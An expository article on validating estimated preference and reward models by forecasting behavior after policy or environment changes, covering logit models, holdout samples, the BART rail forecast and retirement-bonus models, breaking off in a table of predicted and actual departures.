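# Testing estimated preference models by predicting behavior after policy or environment changes

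## How preferences estimated under one policy can predict behavior under another

A preference model assigns values to the options or outcomes that people might choose, and researchers estimate it from past choices. Economists call it a utility function, and machine learning researchers usually call it a reward function. Transport planners fit such models to commuting records, labor economists to surveys of work and income, and AI developers to people's judgments of which of two chatbot answers is better. Researchers often use these models for questions that past data cannot answer directly. For example, planners considering a new train line cannot yet count its passengers, but they may know a good deal about how residents trade travel time against money.

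To test such a model, a researcher estimates it from behavior under one set of conditions, uses it to predict behavior under new conditions, and compares the prediction with what people did. This tests several things at once: the estimated values, the formula that turns values into choices, the assumption that the values stay the same when conditions change (policy invariance), and the description of the new conditions. That description includes auxiliary inputs, such as how long the train will take or who will apply for a benefit. An error in any of these can make the prediction wrong, but two errors can also cancel out and leave a correct prediction.

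### From choices to values

Most models of this kind descend from the random utility model, in which each option's value is a measured part plus a random part and the person picks the highest. For option i,

U(i) = V(i) + ε(i), with V(i) = β₁x₁(i) + β₂x₂(i) + …

The x's are things a researcher can record, such as travel time and fare. The β's are the weights to estimate, and ε stands for everything about the person and the moment that the data leave out. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of travel models, give the standard result. If the ε's are independent and follow a particular bell-like curve, the type-I extreme value distribution, the choice probabilities take the multinomial logit form:

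P(i) = exp V(i) / Σⱼ exp V(j)

Suppose each minute of travel lowers V by 0.04 and each dollar by 0.2. A car trip of 30 minutes and $4 then has V = −2.0, a bus trip of 50 minutes and $2 has V = −2.4, and the formula predicts that 60 percent of commuters will drive. If the city makes the bus free, V for the bus rises to −2.0 and the formula predicts an even split. This prediction is possible even if nobody in the data ever rode a free bus, but it requires that fares varied somewhere in the data and that riders treat a two-dollar subsidy like any other two dollars. The formula also keeps the odds between car and bus the same whatever third option is added (the independence of irrelevant alternatives), which matters when forecasting how many people would take a new train.

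Many choices have consequences for later ones. A worker who retires this year gives up the chance of a larger pension next year. A dynamic discrete choice model handles this by adding, to each option's immediate value, the value of the situation it leads to. Write s for the current situation, s′ for the next one, a for an action, u(s, a) for the immediate measured value and δ for the weight on the future. With logit errors, and leaving out a constant,

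Q(s, a) = u(s, a) + δ · E[W(s′)]

W(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

P(a | s) = exp[Q(s, a) − W(s)]

W(s) is the value the person can expect from the best action before learning the random parts. Because Q and W are defined in terms of each other, the researcher solves the two lines together, often by working backward from the final period. The third line is the logit formula again, with Q in place of V.

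Machine-learning researchers reached these equations from another side. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed sequences of actions, on the assumption that the actions tend to earn high reward. Its maximum-entropy version looks for action probabilities π that earn high reward while staying as random as possible. In each situation they maximize

Σₐ π(a) · Q(s, a) − Σₐ π(a) · log π(a),

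where the second term, minus sign included, is the entropy, a measure of randomness. Setting the derivative to zero, with the probabilities summing to one, makes π(a) proportional to exp Q(s, a). Putting that back into the expression gives log Σₐ exp Q(s, a), which is W(s). Both fields are therefore solving what has the name "soft Bellman equation": the ordinary Bellman equation of dynamic programming takes the largest Q at the point where this one takes the log of the summed exponentials.

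The same equations can be interpreted in different ways, as Tran and colleagues stress. Economists usually read the randomness as tastes and circumstances that the person knows and the researcher does not, but the entropy term can also be just a way to avoid assuming more than the data support. A reward that reproduces the routes people take today may not credibly predict their routes after a toll or a road closure, partly because many rewards fit the same behavior.

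### Why the preferences have to hold still

A preference model can predict behavior under a new policy because it separates people's preferences from the constraints they face. *Structural Models* (Galiani and Pantano, 2021) illustrates this with a person who values consumption and leisure, earns a wage, has some other income and has a fixed number of hours. The wage and other income go into the budget, and the taste for leisure goes into the utility function. Economists call a model with this separation structural. A researcher who only wants to know how hours of work respond to wages can measure the response without a utility function, provided wages have varied for reasons unconnected with the worker. The effect of a country's first income tax is harder to predict this way, because past wage changes may not resemble the tax's brackets and thresholds. With a utility function, the researcher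 can add the tax to the budget and solve again for the person's choice of consumption and leisure.

The economist Jacob Marschak made the case for this separation in 1953. *The Limits of Inference with Theory* (Rust 2014) quotes a definition of structure as the relations that describe human behavior, institutions and technology, together with the probability distribution of the random terms. A new policy changes some of the institutional relations. A statistical summary of past behavior combines all the relations, so it becomes unreliable once one of them changes. If researchers estimate the relations separately, they can replace the ones that changed and keep the rest. This works only if the rest stay the same, which is why Galiani and Pantano, following Marschak, define structure as invariance to changes in the environment.

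*Econometric Policy Evaluation* (Lucas, 1976) made the better-known statement of this point, using it to criticize the large forecasting models that governments then relied on. Those models consisted of equations for how households and firms behave, such as how much households consume out of income and how much firms invest at a given tax rate. Lucas observed that such equations are decision rules, and that sensible people change their rules when policy changes. An equation that fitted well under the old policy is then wrong under the new one, even if the researcher estimated it perfectly.

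One of Lucas's examples concerns a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. The standard estimates treated every change in the credit as permanent. But governments used the credit to fight recessions, and a firm that expects it to end next year has a strong reason to buy now. Assuming a cost of capital of 14 percent and depreciation of 15 percent, Lucas calculated that a credit firms expect to come and go from year to year could move investment about seven times as much as the standard method implied. For a credit that is off for five years on average and then on for one, the ratio was about 4.5, and he expected a somewhat smaller figure once firms take time to adjust. Firms in this example always seek the highest after-tax present value, so their investment differs only because their expectations about the credit differ.

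So this kind of forecast requires stable preferences, but they are not sufficient. The researcher also has to know what people believe about the policy, which Lucas thought possible only where the government announces a rule and people understand it. Preferences may also not be stable. Rust, who broadly favors structural models, doubts that any parameter is truly policy invariant. Researchers therefore need to check invariance case by case, though it may be enough for preferences to stay stable across the change being studied, to the accuracy the decision requires.

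### A welfare benefit that nobody has yet offered

*The Best of Both Worlds* (Todd and Wolpin, 2023) gives an example that requires almost no theory. A government is considering a benefit for single mothers who do not work, but it only has data from a time without the program. The paper uses symbols, but illustrative numbers make the example easier to follow.

A woman has other income of 100 and a wage of 400, and a program would pay her 150 if she did not work. Under the program, she could have 500 by working or 250 by staying home. A second woman, with other income of 250, a wage of 250, and no program, has the same two options. If the two women have the same tastes, the second woman's behavior today predicts the first woman's behavior under the program.

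Under a program with benefit b, a woman with other income y and wage w chooses as if her income were y + b and her wage w − b. To estimate the program's effect, Todd and Wolpin match each woman in the sample with women whose actual income and wage equal her adjusted ones, then subtract her current employment status from the matched women's employment rate. The average of these differences is the predicted effect. For example, if 70 percent of women with a given income and wage work today and 50 percent of their matches do, the first group's employment rate is predicted to fall by 20 percentage points. Predicting the effect of a different benefit level only requires finding new matches.

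The method requires that tastes for work be unrelated to income and wages, since otherwise the second woman is a poor stand-in for the first. The sample must also contain women with the adjusted combinations of income and wage. Surveys record wages only for women who work, so filling in the missing ones requires an assumption about their distribution. Some programs cannot be expressed as a shift in income and wage, which is why most researchers specify an explicit utility function and accept the extra assumptions that come with it.

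In the simplest such function, each woman puts a money value α on not working. Without the program, a woman with income 100 and wage 400 works if α is below 400. With the program, she works only if α is below 250. The program's effect is therefore the share of these women whose α lies between 250 and 400. Variation in wages and incomes without the program is enough to estimate that share.

Now suppose that women dislike claiming the benefit, which Todd and Wolpin call stigma, and let φ be the amount of money that would offset this dislike. At φ = 100, a claim is worth only 50, the threshold for working moves to 350, and only women with α between 350 and 400 stop working. At φ = 150 or more, nobody gains by claiming and the program has no effect. In data from before the program, or from the control group of a randomized experiment, nobody can claim the benefit, so every value of φ fits equally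 well, while the forecasts range from the full effect to none. Because these data do not identify φ, a larger control group would not narrow that range.

The treatment group contains the missing information because the proportion of eligible women who decline the benefit depends on φ. A researcher can reverse the test by estimating the model on the treatment group and using it to predict the control group's behavior. Todd and Wolpin note that errors in recording who is eligible can still be mistaken for stigma, and any forecast for a different benefit level assumes that the stigma stays the same.

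### Why a good fit proves little, and what holding data out adds

The stigma example gives one reason to distrust good fit, because it shows that a model can match the estimation data exactly and still give no information about the quantity that the policy makes relevant. Lucas had made a related point about forecasting models. He considered their short-term accuracy no evidence for their policy comparisons.

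A more mundane reason is how people build models. A researcher tries a specification, checks the fit, adds a group of people with different tastes or changes a functional form, and checks again. Todd and Wolpin call this data mining, without implying dishonesty. After enough rounds, models with quite different structures can fit equally well, standard errors that ignore the search are wrong, and formal tests of fit are biased toward accepting the model. The usual remedy is to predict a holdout sample, which is data kept out of estimation and used only to check predictions.

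*On the Use of Holdout Samples for Model Selection* (Schorfheide and Wolpin, 2012) starts with an objection to holding out data. Under the standard Bayesian account of evidence, an analyst should weigh competing models by how well they explain all the data, using a measure that already penalizes complexity. If nobody has tuned the models to the data, setting some of it aside only loses information.

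Schorfheide and Wolpin's longer treatment, *To Hold Out or Not to Hold Out* (2013), examines what changes when modelers have an incentive to tune their models. In its example, a policy maker has run an experiment with one level of school subsidy and wants to predict the effect of a higher level. Two modelers, whom the policy maker rewards for fit, each offer a theory that ties the subsidy's effect to something that already varies among unsubsidized families, much as the welfare example ties the benefit to wages and incomes.

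If the modelers see all the data, each does best by dropping the theoretical link and fitting the subsidy effect directly. This improves the reported fit, even after the complexity penalty. But the estimate is then roughly the difference between treated and untreated families, which the policy maker could have computed alone, and the model no longer has the theory needed to forecast the effects of other subsidy levels. If the modelers instead see only part of the data and are rewarded for predicting the rest under a suitable scoring rule, they maximize their expected reward by reporting their beliefs honestly.

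In the paper's simulation, with 1,000 families split evenly between the two arms, the policy maker did best by giving the modelers data from only one arm and withholding the other. When the subsidy effect was large, the policy maker then selected the model favored by a full analysis almost every time. When the modelers received a mixture of both arms, this happened at best about 85 percent of the time. Schorfheide and Wolpin say the exact figures depend on the chosen parameters.

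The argument also assumes that the modelers have not seen the held-out data. In the published cases Schorfheide and Wolpin knew of, the researchers had access to both arms and chose what to hold out, so readers have to trust that the held-out data did not influence the final specification. Holding out data also wastes information, and Schorfheide and Wolpin offer a sensible compromise in which the modelers re-estimate on the full sample after scoring. Galiani and Pantano similarly advise using some of the experimental or quasi-experimental variation to estimate the model and reserving some to check it.

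The choice of which data to hold out matters as much as the decision to hold data out. Machine-learning researchers often set aside a random part of the same dataset, which guards against overfitting but doesn't test the model under new conditions. According to Tran and colleagues, held-out trips on an unchanged road network measure how well a model predicts trips for that network and population, but showing that the model has recovered preferences requires an intervention or artificial data with known preferences.

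### Designs for the test, and what counts as passing

The cleanest design holds out one arm of a randomized experiment. The earliest example Todd and Wolpin know of is David Wise's 1985 study of a rent subsidy. Wise estimated a model of housing demand using only the control families, forecast how the subsidized families would behave, and compared the forecast with the experimental result. Because the subsidy was assigned at random, the two groups have the same mix of unobserved tastes, apart from sampling error. If the forecast is clearly wrong, the problem is therefore probably in the model rather than in differences between the families, though the error does not show which of the model's assumptions failed.

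Other researchers estimate a model on data from before a reform and use it to predict what happens afterward. Reforms are far more common than experiments, and they often affect whole populations. But wages, prices and the economy change in the meantime, and people may have anticipated the reform. A dynamic model requires an explicit assumption about whether they did. Todd and Wolpin report that most of the literature treats policy changes as surprises.

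Researchers usually apply both designs to past events whose outcomes are already known. Publishing a forecast before the change prevents them from tuning the model to the result. This is also the most demanding design, because the forecaster has to predict the auxiliary inputs too. For example, a forecaster has only the planned train timetable, while a researcher working afterward can use the travel times passengers actually experienced. If the forecast fails, rerunning the model with the actual inputs helps to separate errors in the estimated preferences from errors in the inputs.

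A model passes the test if its prediction is close to the measured effect, but there is no agreed standard for how close it must be. Todd and Wolpin put "sufficiently" in quotation marks when they refer to accurate forecasts. The measured effect also has a margin of error, and a wide margin makes the test easier to pass. Suppose an experiment finds that a subsidy raised school attendance by 10 percentage points, plus or minus 6. Predictions of 5 and 15 points would both fall within that margin, though they would support very different budgets.

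A stricter standard is whether the model predicts better than a simple rule, such as "nothing will change" or "the effect will equal that of the last similar program." If such a rule had predicted 9 points in the same example, the model's prediction of 5 would still match the experiment, within error, but would have added nothing to the forecast. An inaccurate rule makes the model look better by comparison. Rust credits one set of retirement models for forecasting the response to a company's temporary retirement incentive much more accurately than models with less economic theory.

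The remaining standard is to refit the model on data from after the change and see whether the estimates move. This is the most direct check on policy invariance, and it can show that a forecast was right by luck. If the weight on a minute of travel was 0.04 before a new line opened and 0.07 afterward, a correct forecast of passenger numbers was probably due partly to offsetting errors. Lucas took the constant refitting of the 1970s forecasting equations as a sign that their parameters were drifting. Two decades later Heckman (1999), in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*, judged the empirical record of structural models "at best, mixed" and found that economic data had yielded few stable parameters. Imprecise estimates can look stable even when the underlying preferences have changed, so agreement between the old and new estimates has to be judged alongside their margins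 of error.

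## Forecasting use of San Francisco's new rail system before it opened

In the early 1970s, economists used a random utility model of preferences to forecast demand for the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART), an electric railway that was about to open in the San Francisco area. They later compared the forecast with actual use. Todd and Wolpin count this among the earliest cases in which researchers tested such a model by forecasting demand for something new.

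Daniel McFadden, the Berkeley economist who led the forecasting work, describes it in *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models* (2002). At the time, planners relied on gravity models, which divide a city into zones and assume that travel between two zones rises with their size and falls with travel time. These models average out details that matter for a new railway, such as who has a car and who lives near a station. McFadden's team collected those details from individual commuters in 1972, surveyed a larger group in 1973, and by McFadden's account interviewed the same people again in 1975, when the trains were running.

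According to McFadden, the official forecast in 1973 was that BART would carry about 15 percent of work trips. The logit model's forecast was 6.3 percent, and the actual share in 1975 was 6.2 percent. BART's own forecast of total use was also too high. According to ACCESS Magazine (2016), BART expected 258,500 daily riders in 1975 but had 131,400.

But the 6.3 percent figure excludes people who walk to the BART station. Kenneth Train, who carried out the validation, gives the fuller results in *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test of Disaggregate Travel Demand Models* (1977), a conference paper that preceded a 1978 journal article. With walking included, the model's forecast was 12.3 percent and the actual share was 6.8 percent. The full forecast was closer to the official forecast of 15 percent than to the actual share.

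### How Train made the forecast

Train estimated a multinomial logit model using data on 771 workers' commutes before BART service was available. Of these workers, 429 drove alone, 178 carpooled, 134 walked to a bus and 30 drove to one. The measured value of each option depended on its cost relative to the worker's wage, the minutes spent riding, walking and waiting, and household characteristics such as the number of cars per driver. The estimates implied that workers would give up about 2.4 hours' wages to avoid an hour of walking, and a little over 0.9 hours' wages to avoid an hour of riding a bus.

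Each option's value also included a constant for the average effect of everything the data left out, such as comfort or fear of crime. BART added three options: reaching the station on foot, by bus or by car. Train could calculate their travel times and fares from a description of the network, but could not estimate their constants because the people in the data had never had the chance to ride BART. Train therefore assumed that these unmeasured factors had the same average effect for BART as for buses. Driving to BART received the constant for driving to a bus, and the other two BART options received the constant for walking to a bus.

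Train then applied the model to a sample of workers from 1975 and averaged their predicted probabilities. The table gives the results as percentages of workers. The last two columns show the same comparison after Train removed the option of walking to BART and the four people who had chosen it.

| Way of getting to work | Forecast, all options | Actual, all options | Forecast, no walking to BART | Actual, no walking to BART |
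|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 53.2 | 59.5 | 55.8 | 59.9 |
| Carpool | 21.0 | 21.6 | 22.9 | 21.7 |
| Bus, reached on foot | 11.4 | 10.7 | 12.5 | 10.8 |
| Bus, reached by car | 2.2 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| BART, reached on foot | 7.5 | 0.6 | – | – |
| BART, reached by bus | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| BART, reached by car | 3.9 | 5.2 | 5.3 | 5.2 |
| **All BART** | **12.3** | **6.8** | **6.3** | **6.2** |

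The last two columns match McFadden's published figures for every mode once the two bus rows are added together. Removing the walking option is a reasonable way to check how the model performs on the remaining options, but it isn't a forecast, because nobody could have known which option to remove without the 1975 data.

The close match is also partly luck. If four people were 0.63 percent of the 1975 sample, it contained about 635 workers, of whom about 43 used BART. With a sample this small, BART's estimated share has a margin of error of about two percentage points either way. The sample is therefore too small to reliably establish agreement to within a tenth of a point, but the full forecast of 12.3 percent is well outside the margin of error.

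The model also did not clearly beat a forecast of no change. Public transport carried 21.3 percent of the workers in the estimation sample and 18.9 percent of those in the 1975 sample, but the model forecast 25.9 percent for 1975. A no-change forecast would have missed by 2.4 percentage points, while the model missed by 7. This comparison is rough because the two samples may have contained different mixes of people. A no-change forecast also can't show how passengers would divide between buses and trains, which was the main thing planners wanted to know.

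### Why the model forecast too many walkers

Some of the error came from the inputs. The team calculated transit times from a computer description of the network. For 1975, it adapted a description that planners had drawn up for 1980, removing the bus lines that did not yet exist but not lengthening the walks to the remaining stops. As a result, the average walk to a bus was 1.78 times as long in the 1972 data as in the 1975 data, although the bus system had hardly changed. Train thought this could explain why the bus forecasts were too high. It could not explain the error in the forecast for walking to BART, because planners knew fairly accurately where the stations would be.

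Train refitted the model on the 1975 data to look for another cause. Workers did not value a minute of walking, waiting or riding significantly differently for BART and buses, even though BART stations often stood among car parks, which might have made the walk less pleasant, and BART trains were more comfortable. But the constant was significantly lower for walking to BART than for walking to a bus, which meant that something the survey had not recorded was putting people off walking to BART.

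In a simple logit model, correcting the forecast share from 7.5 to 0.6 percent requires lowering the option's measured value by about 2.5. With Train's estimates, that is equivalent to adding more than half an hour of walking to the daily round trip. McFadden later attributed the error to overestimating people's willingness to walk, a different explanation from Train's. Only four people in the 1975 sample walked to BART, so the data are little help in choosing between the two explanations.

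Researchers could not have estimated BART's constant from commuting data from 1972, however much they had, just as they cannot estimate the stigma of claiming welfare from data that predate the program. A logit model can predict the use of any new option from its measured attributes, but the researcher has to assume a value for everything else about it.

### The red bus and the blue bus

Train also considered whether the fault lay in the logit formula itself, and specifically in the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). To derive this property, divide the formula for one option by the formula for another. Both have the same denominator, which cancels:

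P(i) / P(j) = exp V(i) / exp V(j) = exp[V(i) − V(j)]

The values of other options do not appear on the right-hand side, so adding or removing one cannot change the odds between i and j. Under the formula, a new option must take the same proportion of users from every existing option. When an option disappears, as when a hospital closes, its users move to the remaining options in proportion to those options' existing shares.

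The standard counterexample, which TU Berlin's *Discussion of modeling assumptions* also uses, involves two buses that differ only in color. Suppose 80 percent of commuters drive and 20 percent take a blue bus, so the odds are four to one. The operator then adds a red bus with the same route, fare and timetable. Logit gives the two buses equal shares and keeps the car's odds against the blue bus at four to one. The predicted shares are therefore in the ratio 4:1:1, or 66.7 percent for the car and 16.7 percent for each bus. If commuters don't care about color, the correct shares are 80, 10 and 10 percent, so logit wrongly predicts that one driver in six will switch to a bus.

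The mistake comes from treating the random parts of the options' values as independent. Someone who dislikes the blue bus for reasons missing from the data, such as motion sickness, will dislike the red one for the same reasons. But the logit model draws the random part of the red bus's value separately, so it predicts that some people who rejected the blue bus will choose the red one.

IIA also made Train's forecast simple to calculate, because it let Train add three BART options to a model estimated on four others. Other models can handle new options too, though they also need some assumption about which existing options the new one resembles, so Train overstated the case in writing that the forecast would have been impossible without IIA. The property also applies only among people who are identical in the model. Train's model distinguished commuters by car ownership, income and other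 characteristics, so its forecasts for the whole sample did not have to keep the odds fixed.

Logit should overpredict total public transport use if the bus and BART options are close substitutes, and it overpredicted by 37 percent. Train therefore tried two models in which people first choose between driving alone, carpooling and public transport, and then choose among the public transport options. One represented public transport by the option each person was most likely to choose, and overpredicted by 35 percent. The other combined the attributes of all the public transport options, and overpredicted by 22 percent. Train concluded that logit's IIA property was not the main cause of the error. However, the second model removed about two-fifths of logit's error in total public transport use, so the choice of formula also mattered.

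### Testing and relaxing the property

McFadden, Train and William Tye published diagnostic tests for IIA in 1977. One approach is to add one option's attributes to the measured value of another and check whether they help explain choices, which they should not if IIA holds.

A better-known test appears in *Specification Tests for the Multinomial Logit Model* (McFadden and Hausman, 1984). The researcher estimates the model on all the options, drops one or more of them, and estimates it again on the people who chose from those that remain. If IIA holds, both versions estimate the same weights, so the results should differ only by chance. With b for the full estimates, b* for the restricted ones, and C and C* for their covariance matrices, which measure their imprecision, the test statistic is

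(b* − b)′ (C* − C)⁻¹ (b* − b)

A large value is evidence against IIA, but such tests can be unreliable in practice. *A Monte Carlo study of tests for the independence of irrelevant alternatives* (Fry and Harris, 1996) applied six tests to artificial choices. Most of the tests that split up the set of options performed very poorly, both at accepting IIA when it held and at detecting when it failed.

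Even a perfect test would be seriously limited for forecasting use of a new option, because it can only cover options that people already have. Commuting data from 1972 might have shown that walking to a bus and driving to a bus were close substitutes, but not whether BART would compete mainly with the bus or with the car.

The nested logit model relaxes IIA by grouping similar options. It adds a parameter λ, usually between 0 and 1, for how independent the random parts are within a group. In the bus example, give each bus a measured value of 0 and the car a value of log 4. The nested formula then gives

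P(car) = 4 / (4 + 2^λ)

At λ = 1, the random parts are independent and the car's share is 66.7 percent, as in ordinary logit. The car's share rises to 73.9 percent at λ = 0.5 and approaches 80 percent as λ approaches 0 and the buses become perfect substitutes. McFadden and Hausman also propose testing IIA by checking whether λ equals 1.

Nested logit still imposes IIA among the options inside each group, and the researcher has to choose the groups. Mixed logit is more flexible because it lets the weights β vary from person to person. The choice probability is the logit formula averaged over the distribution f(β) of those weights:

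P(i) = ∫ [exp(β·x(i)) / Σⱼ exp(β·x(j))] f(β) dβ

To see why this helps, suppose that 80 percent of commuters strongly prefer cars and 20 percent strongly prefer buses. IIA holds within each group, but adding a red bus draws almost nobody from the car group and about half of the blue bus's riders from the bus group. The overall shares are then close to 80 percent for cars and 10 percent for each bus. Mixed logit can still be wrong if the researcher chooses a poor distribution for the weights. *Specification test on mixed logit models* (Hahn, Hausman and Lustig, 2020) extended the 1984 test to these models.

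### Do the richer models forecast new options better?

Brownstone and Train (1999), in *Forecasting new product penetration with flexible substitution patterns*, compared mixed logit with ordinary logit on demand for alternative-fuel cars, which were then barely on sale. They used a survey in which 4,654 California households chose among hypothetical cars that ran on gasoline, electricity, methanol or compressed natural gas. Mixed logit fitted the choices significantly better, but the two models gave similar estimates of how people trade one attribute for another. For example, the ratio of the price weight to the driving-range weight was 0.53 in one model and 0.51 in the other.

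The forecasts differed more. Ordinary logit predicted that a new small electric car would draw equally from gasoline cars of every size, while mixed logit predicted that it would draw more from small ones. The mixed logit forecast is more plausible but less encouraging for policy, because replacing small cars saves less fuel.

In one version of their model, Brownstone and Train let the weight on price vary across households according to a normal distribution. Because that distribution has no upper or lower limit, some simulated households liked high prices, and the model predicted that a 20 percent rise in the price of large gasoline cars would increase the share of buyers choosing a large, expensive one. They then used a distribution that makes every household dislike high prices. The revised model fitted the survey almost exactly as well as a simpler mixed logit with a fixed weight on price,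 so there was no way to tell from the survey data which forecast to trust. Yet the revised model predicted considerably less switching away from large cars when their price rose.

Brownstone and Train did not compare their forecasts with actual sales, which might have settled the question. They found that mixed logit fits better and gives more believable patterns of substitution, but this is weaker evidence than a successful forecast of sales after a launch. There is also reason to be cautious about the survey itself, because a companion paper by Brownstone, Bunch and Train (2000), *Joint Mixed Logit Models of Stated and Revealed Preferences for Alternative-Fuel Vehicles*, found that models estimated only on hypothetical choices gave implausible forecasts and needed data on actual purchases to be realistic.

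Comparisons with real behavior are scarce. In travel research, Dixit, Cats and colleagues (2023) note in *Validation of a multi-modal transit route choice model using smartcard data* that people consider validation important but seldom do it. The few results on varying tastes are mixed. ISPOR's *Can Discrete Choice Experiment Technique Predict Real-World Healthcare Decisions?* (2019) describes a study, co-written by Esther de Bekker-Grob, in which hypothetical choices predicted health decisions, provided that the model allowed for differences in people's tastes and in how consistently they chose. In *How Well Do Structural Demand Models Work?* (2018), Pathak and Shi tested forecasts of Boston families' school choices that they had published before a reform, and found that letting tastes vary at random made little difference. They suggest that their data already included much of what makes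 families differ, such as the walking distance from each home to each school. If so, mixed logit should help most when researchers have the least information about the people choosing.

Some of the most direct tests of launch forecasts come from marketing, where the gains came from better data rather than a richer account of substitution. *Predicting new service adoption with conjoint analysis* describes 2,679 music consumers who made hypothetical choices before a new streaming service launched and reported their actual decisions five months afterward. Predictions were more accurate when the survey gave respondents a material reason to answer truthfully, and when it asked them separately whether they would really buy the option they had picked.

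*Preference Learning and Demand Forecast* offers one explanation for why incentives help. People may not know their preferences for a new product until they work them out, and they make that effort only if the choice might count. The paper's method varies the probability that respondents will have to buy what they choose, and uses the pattern of answers to forecast demand when every choice is real.

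Harz, Hohenberg and Homburg tested a forecasting method that follows potential buyers through the steps toward a purchase instead of using a logit formula. They showed 631 potential buyers two forthcoming products in virtual reality and compared their forecasts with first-year sales. The error was 1.9 percent for one product and 20 percent for the other. When they reran the second forecast with the company's actual advertising spending, the error rounded to zero. Two products are too few to establish the method's accuracy, but in the second case, as in the BART bus forecasts, much of the error came from an input unrelated to preferences.

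### When a new option changes the value of the old ones

All the models so far assume that BART may take users from the car and the bus but does not change how much a person values either one. That assumption may be wrong. Suppose commuters split evenly between a $2 bus that takes 50 minutes and a $6 train that takes 30, and the operator adds an $8 train that takes 35. Hardly anyone should choose the new train, because it is slower and more expensive than the other one. But it may make the $6 train look like a bargain, and that train's share may rise from 50 to 55 percent. Researchers call this a decoy effect. It is one of several context effects, in which the available options influence how people value each of them.

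No random utility model with fixed values can produce that rise, however its random parts are correlated. Anyone who ranks the $6 train highest of three options must also rank it above the bus when those are the only two options, so adding the third can only lower the $6 train's share or leave it unchanged. Mixed logit has the same limit. Brownstone and Train cite a proof that it can approximate any random utility model as closely as desired, but the proof does not cover models in which the value of one option depends on the attributes of another.

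Weaker context effects are harder to notice. If the new train makes the old one only slightly more attractive, the old train's share may still fall, but by less than it otherwise would. A mixed logit model could fit this pattern by treating the two trains as poor substitutes. It would then give wrong forecasts for a third train that did not have the same effect on people's perceptions.

McFadden came to regard such effects as important, and wrote that people's perceptions depend on context especially when the options are unfamiliar, as a new railway is. He still expected simple models to be roughly right in many cases, because people learn rules that keep them from straying too far from their own interests. Commuters who have had years to compare routes may well have learned such rules. The argument gives less reason to trust simple models in the first months of a new service, when commuters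 have had little time to learn them.

A researcher can represent context effects by letting each option's value depend on the attributes of the others. As Brownstone and Train note, the resulting model no longer describes people as maximizing a stable utility, so economists can't use it in the usual way to calculate who gains from a policy. Estimating the model also requires data on how people choose when the new option is available, and these don't exist before it launches. A survey can provide a substitute by showing some respondents only the existing options and others the same options plus the new one. The forecast's accuracy then depends on whether people respond to the new option in the survey as they will when it opens.

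## Predicting retirement after pension changes

Forecasting retirement is easier in one way than forecasting use of a new railway. A pension reform usually leaves people with the same two options, to keep working or to stop, and changes only what each one pays, so the researcher does not have to guess a constant for an option nobody has tried.

In *Three Models of Retirement* (1992), the best-known early test, Lumsdaine, Stock and Wise used the personnel records of a large American firm that offered some of its office workers a bonus to leave in 1982. They estimated several models from departures in 1980 and used them to predict departures under the bonus. They made these predictions after the fact, since the records already covered 1982. Rust's praise for retirement models is based largely on this study.

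### A temporary bonus for leaving

The sample consisted of 993 men in nonmanagerial office jobs who were at least 50 at the start of 1980. Of these, 800 were still at the firm in 1982.

The firm's ordinary pension already gave them strong reasons to leave at particular ages. A man who left before 55 lost about 7 percent of his pension for each year he claimed it before 65, which roughly offset the extra years of payments. If he left at 55 or later, he lost only about 3 percent a year. For a typical 50-year-old with 20 years' service, staying until 55 raised the value of his retirement benefits from about $33,000 to $56,000, an increase of more than a year's pay. After 60, staying on often reduced the value of the benefits.

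In 1982 the firm added a bonus of 3 to 12 months' salary for workers who left that year. It covered men aged 55 to 65 who had earned pension rights and everyone over 65, and it was typically largest for workers aged 58 to 62. The workers had not expected the bonus, so the researchers did not have to model their expectations about it.

The records show who left the firm but not whether they stopped working. Sylvester Schieber, a benefits consultant whose comment appears with the study, pointed out that many people who accept such offers start second careers and face a different calculation from people who retire.

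### Three rules for deciding when to leave

In the option value model, a worker compares leaving now with leaving at each later age up to 70, when the firm made retirement compulsory. For a worker aged t, the value of leaving at age r is

V(r) = Σ δ^(s−t) · Y(s)^γ + Σ δ^(s−t) · [k · B(s, r)]^γ

The first sum runs over the working years, from age t to r − 1, and the second over the years from r onward. Y(s) is the wage at age s, B(s, r) is the retirement income at age s of someone who left at r, and δ is the weight on the future. The parameter k measures how much more a dollar is worth when the person does not have to work for it, and γ allows extra dollars to matter less to people with higher incomes. Leaving out random terms and the chance of dying, the worker stays if

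max E[V(r)] > E[V(t)],

where the maximum is over all later ages r. The gap between the two sides is the option value of staying.

The dynamic programming model has the same wages, pensions and kinds of preference, but the worker decides one year at a time and stays if

Y(t)^γ + ε₁ + δ · E[W(t+1)] > E[V(t)] + ε₂

W(t+1) is the value of whichever option turns out to be better next year, so it includes the benefit of being able to wait and see.

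A made-up example shows the difference. Suppose leaving now is worth 105 and leaving next year is worth 95, while staying in the job will turn out to be worth either 130 or 70, with equal chances. Under the option value rule, the worker compares leaving now with the best other plan that can be fixed today, which is to keep working for an average of 100, and so leaves. Under dynamic programming, the worker can stay a year and then leave only if the job turns out to be worth 70. That is worth 112.5 on average (half of 130 plus half of 95), so the worker stays.

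Dynamic programming is the correct calculation for someone who wants to maximize expected value, but few people can do it in their heads. Lumsdaine and colleagues wanted to know which rule came closer to what workers did.

The probit model contains no explicit comparison of retirement dates. It converts a weighted sum of measured variables into a probability:

P(leave) = Φ(a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the best-fitting version that left out age, the x's were next year's wage, the current value of the worker's pension and Social Security rights, and the change in each from working one more year. Another version used only the option value of staying, which the researchers calculated by assuming preferences (k = 1, γ = 1 and δ = 0.95) instead of estimating them.

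### Predicted and actual departures

The table gives the percentage of workers at each age who left during the year. The predictions are for 1982, with the bonus.

| Age | Actual, 1981 | Actual, 1982 | Option value prediction | Dynamic programming prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 9.1 | 8.5 | 13.9 | 10.7 |
| 56 | 6.6 | 4.3 | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| 57 | 6.6 | 10.5 | 23.2 | 26.4 |
| 58 | 3.6 | 17.5 | 29.9 | 38.4 |
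| 59 | 1.4 | 35.2 | 33.5 | 43.0 |
| 60 | 11.3 | 42.5 | 42.4 | 52.4 |
| 61 | 15.9 | 50.8 | 44.8 | 60.4 |
| 62 | 28.1 | 56.6 | 49.8 | 70.3 |
| 63 | 27.6 | 65.2 | 44.4 | 69.3 |
| 64 | 36.7 | 71.4 | 44.5 | 62.2 |
| 65 | 60.0 | 89.5 | 45.4 | 54.3 |

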